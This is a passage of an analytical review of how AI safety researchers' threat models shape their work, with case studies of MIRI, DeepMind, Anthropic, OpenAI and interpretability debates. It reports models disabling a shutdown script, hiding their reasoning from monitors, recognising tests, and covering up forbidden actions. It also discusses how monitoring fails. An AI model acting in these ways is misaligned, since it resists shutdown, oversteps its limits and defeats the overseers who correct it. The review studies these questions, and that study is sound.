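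The entry for iterative alignment has the same difficulty. Its theory of change is a long list of assumptions, including "assume no mesaoptimisers, assume that zero-shot deception is hard". A mesa-optimiser is a network that training has turned into an optimiser with a goal of its own, and zero-shot deception is deception that a model manages without practice. The list also includes the assumptions that progress is generally smooth and that "alignment is a superficial feature". The list is useful for showing what might have to be true for this work to be enough. But the reviewers call iterative alignment leaderless and "unselfconscious", so few of the 500 people doing it are likely to have considered the list, let alone accepted it. An engineer could reject half of it and still improve a model's training because she expects colleagues to deal with scheming.

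### Google DeepMind's approach and what followed

When a company writes its own agenda, readers don't have to guess which threats it has in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are harms that the AI did not know it would cause. Structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

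Google DeepMind's research approach covers only misuse and misalignment. The company leaves out mistakes because it expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe accidents much less likely. It leaves out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. Its position as a developer determined this second choice, even though structural risks could be as dangerous as the risks it works on.

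Their assumptions then narrow down the methods.

| Assumption | What it implies for the work |
| --- | --- |
| AI may go well beyond human ability | Use AI systems to help supervise AI |
| Powerful AI may arrive by 2030 | Prefer methods that fit into current training |
| AI may speed up its own development | Prepare for AI to take on more of the safety work |
| Capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research behind them | Test methods as models improve, and plan only for the next few increases in scale |

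Soares, who expects a sudden jump, would reject the last assumption and much of the plan with it, even though he fears misalignment as much as anyone at DeepMind. Shah and colleagues also say that slower research, such as agent foundations and formal methods, deserves investment, but not as a frontier developer's main approach. With longer timelines, they would have less reason to give this research lower priority. Few agenda documents come closer to stating how different beliefs would change the work researchers choose.

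Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 approach is still the best statement of the DeepMind AGI safety team's vision, so it is fair to code the team's new outputs against it.

| Step in the threat | Output | Does it address the step? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker uses a model's dangerous abilities | Detectors that read Gemini's internal activity for signs of misuse | Yes, though DeepMind hasn't published most of its work on safeguards |
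| A misaligned model plans harm and its monitors miss it | Evidence that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning | Yes, as long as people can read the reasoning |
| People can't judge a superhuman system's work | A theoretical design for debate; the experiments are unpublished | In part |
| A scheming model behaves well in tests | Tests that tempt the model in situations taken from real use | Probably only for less competent schemers |

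The match is good, but Shah and Farquhar acknowledge where it fails. They write that an alignment evaluation project is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Automated auditing is very tractable, but they find it unclear whether it matters for existential safety. A test that deceptive models could not fool would be hugely important, but it looks intractable. The team built an automated auditing tool anyway, so a coder should record that tractability influenced this choice at least as much as the threat did.

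The team used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate alignment problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because near-future Gemini models might drive AI research. This reason follows from assumptions about timelines and acceleration that DeepMind published more than a year before the team reported this work. However, the change would also suit any company that wants its safety staff to improve its product.

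### Anthropic and OpenAI

Arb Research lists several agenda documents for Anthropic. One is *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which Anthropic's alignment science team published in 2025. Its recommendations include evaluating models' capabilities and alignment, understanding how models think, AI control, scalable oversight and resistance to adversaries. The company's outputs from that year fit these recommendations easily. It published a test of whether monitors can catch sabotage, a method for tracing computations inside a model, and classifiers that block attempts to get around safeguards.

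But this test would be hard to fail, because the recommendations cover so much of technical safety that almost any alignment paper would match one. They are suggestions for what researchers should do, and Anthropic's own staff may have chosen other work. The review also lists the recommendations among Anthropic's outputs, so a careless coder could match the document to itself. The dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap allow a stricter check.

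The review lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", although it also lists over a dozen OpenAI outputs, on subjects that include monitoring models' written reasoning and training models not to scheme. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman as saying of OpenAI's researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on", which may help explain why they produced this work without a public agenda. If he is right, even an official agenda would have shown little about why they chose these subjects.

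OpenAI has since published more about its reasoning. In August 2026 it wrote that signals from upcoming models showed it needed "a broader approach" to alignment (quoted on the blog thezvi). The following month its chief scientist gave a fuller account in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He worries that AI will fail to carry human values over to situations unlike its training, and that people won't be able to tell how it will act. He thinks checking whether alignment methods work is arguably even more important than the methods themselves, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation.

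OpenAI's "primary bet" for this is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI has therefore tried not to train on the reasoning, and kept it hidden from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reading the chain of thought addresses the step that worries Pachocki, but he reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix reasoning with communication that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning. He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity, and to build an automated researcher to work on alignment.

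The essay appeared years after OpenAI made this bet. Pachocki writes that the company saw the potential of monitoring while it was developing reasoning models. He acknowledges that it also hid the reasoning to stop others from training their own models on it, but says that monitoring was explicitly the bigger priority. The essay alone can't show how much each reason counted, so a coder would need documents from before the release to check this.

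OpenAI's teams don't all start from Pachocki's threat either. When he discusses the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment, or whether a model holds good principles and applies them in unfamiliar situations. An OpenAI job advertisement says its Alignment Science team works alongside the value alignment efforts and concentrates on instruction-following, honesty and robustness. Another describes a team that focuses on "risks that we can quantify" and on areas where it can make a tangible difference. Someone could choose work on that basis without deciding which catastrophe is most likely.

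These companies would do poorly on the swap test. DeepMind's papers on monitoring written reasoning fit Pachocki's essay about as well as OpenAI's own papers do, and Arb Research lists a joint alignment evaluation under both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their documents may show why all three companies work on monitoring, but do little to explain how the companies differ.

### Asking authors to explain each paper

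Agendas are broad, so it would help if researchers explained each paper separately. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) provides a questionnaire for this, the X-Risk Sheet. Researchers answer fifteen questions, including how their work should reduce existential risk, which hazards it directly affects, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They must also name a way the work could hasten the danger. Finally, they say whether their method makes AI less capable or less profitable, since competing companies may refuse to use such a method unless the law requires them to.

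Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding a direct link between every project and a particular failure. In complex systems, accidents have many interacting causes, and research can help indirectly by making safety features cheaper or improving a field's safety culture. The sheet therefore has separate questions for direct and diffuse effects. Coders should also assess the two separately, or they will mark useful indirect work as irrelevant. But counting diffuse effects also makes it easier to justify any project, since most papers could improve somebody's understanding of safety.

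Another weakness of the sheets as evidence is that researchers could think of a safety case after finishing a paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers as examples, including a well-known one by other researchers on making networks resist adversarial attacks. If outsiders can write a plausible safety case for a finished paper, so can its authors. The sheets don't require authors to say when they thought of their reason, or what they would have worked on if they had feared something else.

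Some researchers did use the sheets. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from human feedback, follows the format and says that progress would reduce the risk from badly specified objectives and from failures of expert oversight. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a sheet, as does *Representation Engineering* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote. The paper on consistency checks also took its explanation from a sheet. Its authors answered "Not applicable" to the question about direct effects, because their tests could only detect unsafe systems. That answer is some evidence of honesty, since they could easily have claimed more.

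According to the ML Safety Newsletter, a 2022 workshop offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risk. A researcher could win a prize by adding a threat model to a finished paper.

The sheets seem to have remained a niche practice, used mostly in 2022 and 2023, while large conferences adopted other forms. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that a major language-processing conference would publish authors' completed checklists, which cover data, computing costs and potential impacts. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors who submit datasets to its evaluations and datasets track to describe how they made the data, its limitations and its intended use. Authors can meet both requirements without naming a catastrophe. A compulsory X-Risk Sheet would give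 coders thousands of dated statements, but many would come from people who had no threat model before they filled in the form.

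## Checking whether work changed when beliefs changed

If a researcher's threat model determines what she works on, her work should change after she adopts a new one. Cases where researchers changed their minds are therefore better evidence than a form they fill in after finishing a paper, which can't show whether different beliefs would have led them to different work. A survey or an agenda document can't test this either, because it records a researcher's beliefs and work at only one moment.

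Checking whether work changed when beliefs changed requires a record of both. Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for one scenario, but they did not record whether the respondents' work changed.

### What else could change the work

Researchers also change their work for reasons unrelated to which catastrophe they worry about. Someone who now expects powerful AI in three years rather than twenty may drop a theory that would take ten years to develop. A method may fail, or a funder may start paying for something else. An organisation can change direction because new people run it, even if nobody has changed their mind.

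One way to separate these causes is to compare people whose threat models changed with those whose didn't. Suppose 12 of 40 researchers who became more worried about coups changed fields within two years, as did 8 of 40 whose worries stayed the same. New grants and tools reached both groups. If the groups are otherwise alike, the new worry accounts for only about 4 of the 12 moves. Without data like these, the evidence is a few public changes of direction and the reasons people gave for them.

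A rough formula helps in judging those reasons:

value of a project = chance of the threat × chance that the project succeeds in time × share of the risk that success would remove

Suppose a group puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 80%. It thinks its alignment research has a 10% chance of succeeding in time, a campaign for a treaty has a 2% chance, and either success would remove the same share of the risk. The research is then five times as valuable as the campaign, and this ratio stays the same if the group raises its estimate of the threat to 95%. But if the research's chance of success falls to 1% and the campaign's rises to 4%, the campaign becomes four times as valuable.

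A new view of how a threat arises can explain why someone switches from one remedy for it to another, but greater fear of the threat alone can't. For example, behavioural tests are much less useful against a scheming model than against one that learned from flawed rewards.

### When the arguments changed but the conclusion stayed

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, studied such a change across the whole field. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the early case for worrying about AI, which treated alignment as the main problem and assumed that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. Adamczewski considered that assumption crucial to three of the book's claims: that a single system could gain a decisive advantage, that developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a system might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on them.

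Christiano and Katja Grace later argued for working on alignment without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They expected misaligned AI to spread through the economy and gradually reduce the influence of human values. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* notes that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential. People still concluded that they should work on AI, and Adamczewski found it unclear which argument motivated whom.

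On a charitable reading, people had several independent reasons to work on AI safety all along. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from a sudden takeover, 5% from gradual misalignment and 5% from misuse. If these risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 19%. If she then rules out a sudden takeover, about 10% remains. That is still plenty of reason to work on AI safety, but she should be about half as worried and lose interest in projects that help only with a sudden takeover.

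On an uncharitable reading, people had already decided that AI safety mattered and looked for new reasons when the old ones weakened. In that case, neither their level of worry nor their projects would change much when an argument failed.

The reasons for worry may also be less independent than they look. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that arms races depend on people expecting that sudden growth in capabilities will give the first developer an advantage. Doubts about sudden growth should then weaken the argument about races too, and total worry should fall further than in the example.

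There is some sign that the work did change. Experiments on ordinary machine-learning systems became the field's default, as we would expect if fewer people feared a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But better models also made those experiments easier, so they might have become the default anyway. The field's arguments may even have changed without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers brought new ones. To test whether changes in belief affected the work, we have to follow particular people or groups.

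### MIRI turns from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on technical alignment research, much of it mathematical. In a January 2024 strategy update, it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and a broad audience to understand why.

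MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It also thought that events such as the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss that danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gives the same two reasons, saying that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

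MIRI's threat model stayed the same. It still expected people to lose control to AI smarter than themselves and to die as a result. Pessimism about alignment may not have been enough to change its work either. Yudkowsky published a despairing post about "death with dignity" in 2022, but MIRI adopted the new strategy in 2023, after ChatGPT drew public attention to the subject. This timing suggests that the prospect of successful policy work mattered at least as much as the failure of research.

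MIRI did much more than announce a change. Answering a question from Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications team described a new Technical Governance Team, a new communications team, some work in Washington and much less alignment research than before. The forum's page on MIRI lists a later research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, whose title combines the old threat with the new kind of work. By December 2024, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments together suspended frontier AI research.

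New leadership could also explain the change. Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive around the same time. He had been its chief operating officer, so he did not bring the strategy from outside, but he may have been readier than others to adopt it. Lack of money seems a less likely cause. MIRI had enough reserves for about two years at the end of 2024, although this doesn't show what its donors wanted in 2023. New staff don't explain the change, because MIRI set up the new teams as a result of the strategy.

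If MIRI had chosen work to suit its staff's skills, it would have kept doing mathematics. One commenter on its strategy update worried that MIRI had probably recruited staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment, and that policy work might need quite different people. MIRI's change of strategy is therefore fairly strong evidence that beliefs can redirect work, although the beliefs that changed were about which remedy could succeed.

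### Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives up on complete understanding

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train to break down another model's internal activity into many candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method, hoping it would make any model's activity readable. The team then tested whether the method helped with a practical task.

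Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests with tricks absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's internal activity, did this almost perfectly. A detector built on about 20 of the autoencoder's concepts could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

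The team then cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. It did not think its own result was enough to justify this, but other groups had found similar failures on other tasks. Smith and colleagues also said they might return to the work if a particularly important and tractable research direction emerged, or if there was significant progress on the method's main faults, and neither condition depends on which catastrophe is most likely.

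In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on current models to measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained the approach with an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern in the model's activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found the pattern by comparing activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

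The DeepMind team was disappointed with the progress of its earlier approach, and newer models had more interesting behaviour to study. It also listed the beliefs its new approach depends on, which few groups do. It wanted work to pay off within about ten years, and it thought AGI was likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it valued work that would help by then. But it would still favour quick feedback from experiments if AGI were 20 years away. By its own account, short timelines made the change more urgent but weren't necessary for it.

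The team's main fear did not change. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team says it does this work because it is highly concerned about existential risk from AGI. One of its aims is to find out whether a model that causes harm was scheming or merely confused. In an early attempt, the researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it could not work out how to both finish its mathematics tasks and accept shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

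A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely start with a theory of change, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. This disagreement is about how science progresses, and someone who shares all the team's fears could take either side.

While DeepMind's group became less hopeful about fully understanding networks and moved away from that goal, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, became more hopeful. He had accepted the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers have to untangle a network before they can study it. In an older image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense on their own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes this to ordinary faults in the model's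 design and reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret once these are fixed. He now wants the field to pursue full understanding and recommends studying neurons and circuits directly, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

### Anthropic's interpretability team turns to immediate needs

Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved substantially over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

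Anthropic had published one such translation method that May, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

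Lindsey also gives reasons based on the behaviour of recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

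However, the incidents can't have started the shift, because they began to come to light in July 2026 and Lindsey's team had audited Sonnet 4.5 the year before. That audit makes it more likely that unreliable tests started the shift and the incidents added urgency later.

This case comes closer to a change of threat model than MIRI's or DeepMind's. Anthropic's researchers already feared misaligned AI, but they now have more reason to expect that models won't write down their harmful reasoning and that people who read the output will miss it. This new belief concerns one step on the path to catastrophe, and it gives them a direct reason to build monitors that read a model's internal activity. The same team had also just acquired better tools for building these monitors, so it is hard to separate the effect of the belief from that of the tools.

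### Moving towards a different threat

Someone who moved from one threat to another would provide a clearer test. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, looks like such a case. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists Davidson's earlier reports for a research team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The reports covered when powerful AI would arrive, how quickly it would then improve and whether it could cause explosive economic growth. By 2025 Davidson was writing about small groups using AI to seize power.

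Carlsmith does not say why Davidson moved, but his account of the team suggests one explanation. The team wanted to know whether AI would arrive soon, develop fast, have big effects and be bad. Coups belong under the last question, so Davidson may have reached them by working through the list. He may also have learned along the way that if AI improves very quickly, even a small lead can give one project far greater abilities than anyone else, which makes a coup easier. In that case, his research would have changed his threat model, which then changed what he researched.

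*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a wider move in the same direction. A decade ago, longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. The author thinks they now more often work on other dangers, such as extreme concentration of power. The suggested reasons are that alignment looks more promising, AI is progressing quickly and people are worried about how the United States is governed. The author also finds sociological reasons plausible and is unsure how much to conclude from the shift.

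Worry about American government is a new view of the threat, while the belief that progress is fast concerns timelines. The belief that alignment looks more promising is harder to classify, because it makes alignment research seem more tractable but also makes a catastrophe from misalignment seem less likely. One researcher might leave alignment because the problem seems to be under control, while another might stay because the work is finally succeeding. MIRI moved away from alignment research because it thought the work was failing.

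### Tractability, timelines or a new threat

| Case | View of the threat | Change in work | Best-supported cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, 2023–24 | Unchanged | From technical research to policy and communications | Research looked too slow, and an international agreement more achievable |
| Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Unchanged | Less basic research on sparse autoencoders | A simpler method did better |
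| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Unchanged | From complete reverse-engineering to practical tasks | Slow progress and better models to study, with short timelines as a further reason |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | More doubt that people can monitor written reasoning | From full explanation to monitoring and investigations | New tools and immediate needs, perhaps with the new doubt |
| Davidson, by 2025 | Coups became a focus | From forecasting AI progress to studying coups | Unknown |

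Tractability is a plausible cause of all four changes by organisations. The role of timelines is less clear. MIRI changed its work partly because it doubted that alignment research would have time to succeed unless policy provided more time. But according to its strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky also think people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance it. So they would not consider ordinary alignment research a good choice even with a few more years.

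These cases support the view that beliefs shape research, but mostly through the separate questions that Christiano described to Nanda in 2021, such as how well people will be able to understand AI systems. They are much weaker evidence that new threat models matter less than tractability. All three organisations continued to fear misaligned AI, and fearing a threat more or less doesn't change which remedy for it is best. A change in threat model could have changed their work only if they had adopted a new view of how the threat arises or a new main threat, and only Anthropic's change shows much sign of either.

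Public announcements also give a biased sample. An institute that exists to prevent loss of control to AI can change its methods and keep its purpose, but if it decided that coups were the main danger, many of its staff and donors might leave. An individual who reaches that conclusion can take another job, often without publishing an explanation. A fairer test would be to follow everyone who worked on these teams before the changes, including those who left, and ask them what they now fear, what they now do and which changed first.

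## Checking whether the work would help if the threat were real

A thought experiment is quicker than following researchers through a change of mind, which takes years, and it also works for the many who never change theirs. A critic accepts a researcher's threat model, even if it seems wrong, and assumes that her project achieves everything she hopes for. The critic then traces the threat model to the catastrophe and looks for a step at which her result would have stopped it. If there is none, the work fails by her own standards. This tests the logical claim. To test the counterfactual claim, the critic imagines the researcher with a different threat model and asks whether she would still do the same work.

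Suppose a researcher fears scheming and tests how models behave before release. Even if her tests catch every model that misbehaves during testing, they will miss the model she fears, which behaves well until nobody can correct it. That model would pass, the company would release it, and the catastrophe would happen anyway. A monitor that detected the model's plan in its internal activity could have prevented the release if managers had acted on the warning. If the researcher then started worrying about criminals who use AI instead of scheming, her tests would be useful against them, and she would have a good reason to continue. But she was doing the same work before she had that reason, so something other than her threat model probably led her to it.

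| Would success help against her threat? | Would she do the same work under another threat model? | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Her threat model guides her work, and her reasoning is sound |
| Yes | Yes | The work helps against both threats, or she chose it for other reasons |
| No | No | Her threat model guides her work, but her reasoning is faulty |
| No | Yes | Her threat model has little to do with her work |

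Different beliefs can justify the same work, so the critic should pick a replacement belief under which her own estimates would favour another project. Researchers can also test themselves with *Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise from a 2023 workshop in which interpretability researchers work out exactly what they are aiming for and why.

A critic should ask how much less likely the catastrophe becomes if the work succeeds. Requiring the work to be sufficient or necessary for preventing the catastrophe sets the standard too high. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes interpretability as "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". Even if that is true, interpretability may be well worth doing. A seat belt is neither sufficient nor necessary for surviving a crash, but it makes survival much more likely.

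### Soares on plans that miss the hard part

In 2022 Soares applied this kind of test to more than a dozen plans for aligning AI. He assumed AI would go through a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability that he expects alignment not to survive. For each plan, he asked whether its success would help keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through the jump.

He illustrated the difficulty with an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, yet he thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would still be making it after the jump. Truth is much harder to specify than diamond, so a plan to train truthful AI assumes that an even harder problem has already been solved.

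| Plan | What Soares expects at the jump | His verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train AI to tell the truth | Nothing keeps it truthful | Assumes the problem away |
| Train a second system to report what the first one knows | The reporter can't follow the new concepts, or it makes the jump too and may stop reporting honestly | Assumes the problem away |
| Divide AI into specialised services | The services are too weak to matter, or one of them is dangerous | Tries to avoid the problem |
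| Get AI companies to cooperate | They gain time but still lack a technical solution | Tries to avoid the problem |
| Interpretability | The tools help only if they still work and people can use them to redirect the AI | Worth doing, but current work aims too low |
| Natural abstractions | People can recognise the AI's new concepts | Would solve a large part of the problem, but is unlikely to succeed |

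The last plan is John Wentworth's. He suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people might be able to recognise the concepts of even a very alien mind. Soares doubts this but praises the plan because he thinks it would help if it worked.

He counted about four approaches that might address part of the hard problem and at least nine that assumed it away or tried to bypass it. He feared "death by problem not assailed" more than a problem too hard to solve. If each relevant project had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 8% with four projects and about 87% with a hundred.

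In the comments, Shah agreed that the plans he considers don't engage much with such a jump. He thought the jump was unlikely and was trying to solve alignment "in the worlds I do expect". Soares had assumed his own threat model, not Shah's, so Shah's work could fail this test and still make sense given what Shah believed. The reply is also some evidence for the counterfactual claim, because Shah gave his expectations as the reason for what he worked on. In disputes over research that assumes a hostile model, critics and defenders often disagree in the same way about which systems would cause the catastrophe.

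Christiano objected that Soares was too vague. He listed several ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for better strategies internally or inventing new ways to think, and found none that would clearly make his approach fail. He wanted Soares to describe what the AI would be computing after gaining such abilities, so researchers could check whether a particular method would fail. Wentworth answered that making the problem concrete might be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on concrete problems may never get to it.

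Soares had also warned that he might be misrepresenting some plans. An author of the paper on truthful AI replied that he had never considered truthfulness training, by itself, a plan for solving the central problems of alignment. The paper was partly about governance. A critic therefore has to check what the researchers meant to achieve before asking whether success would be enough.

The critique holds up well as a conditional claim. If the jump happens, most of these plans do little to keep AI aligned through it, as Shah largely conceded. This doesn't show that researchers who expect no jump chose badly. It is more troubling for people like Ngo, who gave Soares's view roughly a 20% chance of being right. If many researchers agree with Ngo, only a handful of people were working on a danger that the field considers fairly likely. That could still be reasonable if the work were nearly hopeless,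 but Ngo wanted more people to aim at worlds where alignment is hard.

### Nineteen reasons for interpretability

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19 arguments Nanda had heard for why interpretability would reduce existential risk. At least one of them is likely to hold after almost any change of threat model, so readers can't tell from the list which threat led anyone to the work.

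A long list of arguments is also less reassuring if they all depend on the same assumption. If each of the 19 arguments had an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 62%. But if they all depended on researchers learning to read networks reliably, and that had a 20% chance of happening, the chance that at least one was right could be no higher than 20%, however many arguments Nanda added.

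Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) rejects nearly all of the arguments on Nanda's list. His general objection is that researchers with several aims should pursue each one directly, rather than hope that one kind of research will serve them all.

One argument for interpretability was that it would help people predict future AI systems. Segerie replied that researchers mostly used it to explain behaviour after the fact and had predicted little with it. The other argument was that a company could use it to check a model for deception. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a debate with a researcher from the safety organisation Apollo, Segerie argued that such an audit was infeasible. He also thought conceptual advances were more urgent, and warned that successful interpretability could help people build more capable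 AI.

Most of these objections are about whether the research will succeed or whether something else would work better. A reliable audit for deception would clearly help someone who fears scheming, so interpretability passes the test for that threat. Only the warning about capabilities is about harm that successful research could cause. Someone could accept most of Segerie's critique and still think that interpretability researchers chose a remedy that fits the threat they fear, but were too optimistic about how tractable it is.

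Ngo strongly disagreed with judging new science this way, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. This is a limit of the test, since a critic can follow only the steps that somebody has already thought of. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages, so a critic in 1900 could not have found out how that work would protect a bank. But Ngo's reply applies equally well to agent foundations or any other basic research, so it doesn't explain why someone should choose interpretability in particular.

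*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that a general critique like Segerie's has to establish that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. Defenders can answer by describing fairly ordinary futures in which it does. Segerie acknowledged that he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

Later results support a weaker version of Segerie's critique. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that interpretability can already help expose hidden misbehaviour, but sparse autoencoders did no better in that audit than a much simpler method. This fits his advice to pursue each aim directly.

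*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers follow this advice and keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on a practical task, they may lose the work that would have produced understanding. It also casts doubt on newer tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, because users can't trace which part of the activity produced a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had. A company that relied on such a tool to look for scheming could be reassured by a false description.

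### Searching where the light is

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, extends the criticism to the whole field. He begins with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster. By December 2024 he had basically given up. Some shared methods had formed, but he thought the field had drifted from the most important problems towards easier ones.

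This can happen even if every researcher is sincere. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, a researcher has a 5% chance of a publishable result on the hard problem and a 60% chance on the easier one, and anyone without a result after two years leaves. About 5 people then remain on the hard problem and 42 on the easier one. Nobody changed their mind, and each of the 42 may be doing work that would help against the threat they fear. A critic who assessed each researcher separately could approve of every choice and miss how few people were left on the hard problem.

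A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* proposed another cause of the drift toward easier problems. MIRI had pioneered the more theoretical research that Wentworth values, and when it all but declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. If this is right, easier problems attracted people partly because the alternative looked hopeless.

The joke also depends on the drunk knowing where he lost his keys, whereas researchers disagree about where the solution is. Suppose they give a probability p that it is under the streetlight. If it is there, a search will find it 90% of the time. If it is in the park, a search in the dark will find it 5% of the time. Then the streetlight is the better place to start when:

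0.9p > 0.05(1 − p), or p > about 5%

Wentworth's criticism therefore applies to someone just starting to look only if the answer is almost certainly in the park. It is much stronger when many people are already searching under the light. If the chance that the answer is under the light starts at 30%, it falls to about 4% after the first search there fails, and the next person should try the park. In alignment, this means asking what the easier research has already failed to find, which is hard to judge while its methods are still improving.

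### When solving a problem could bring the danger closer

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that successful safety work could be harmful, whereas the critics so far mostly assume that it would at worst be useless. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers recognise and understand it, and illegible if they don't. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may release one with an unsolved problem they can't see. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

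Suppose the legible problems will take five years to solve, or three if more researchers join, and the illegible ones will take four. If leaders release powerful AI as soon as they see no unsolved problem, they will release it after five years without the extra researchers, when both kinds of problem have been solved. With the extra researchers, they will release it after three years, a year before the illegible problems are solved. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives examples of problems he has tried to make legible, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking precautions, and the possibility that attackers will keep an advantage over defenders.

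Commenters doubted that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved before releasing powerful AI. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If competition makes leaders release powerful AI after three years regardless of what remains unsolved, extra work on legible problems does not make the release happen sooner, and it may solve those problems in time.

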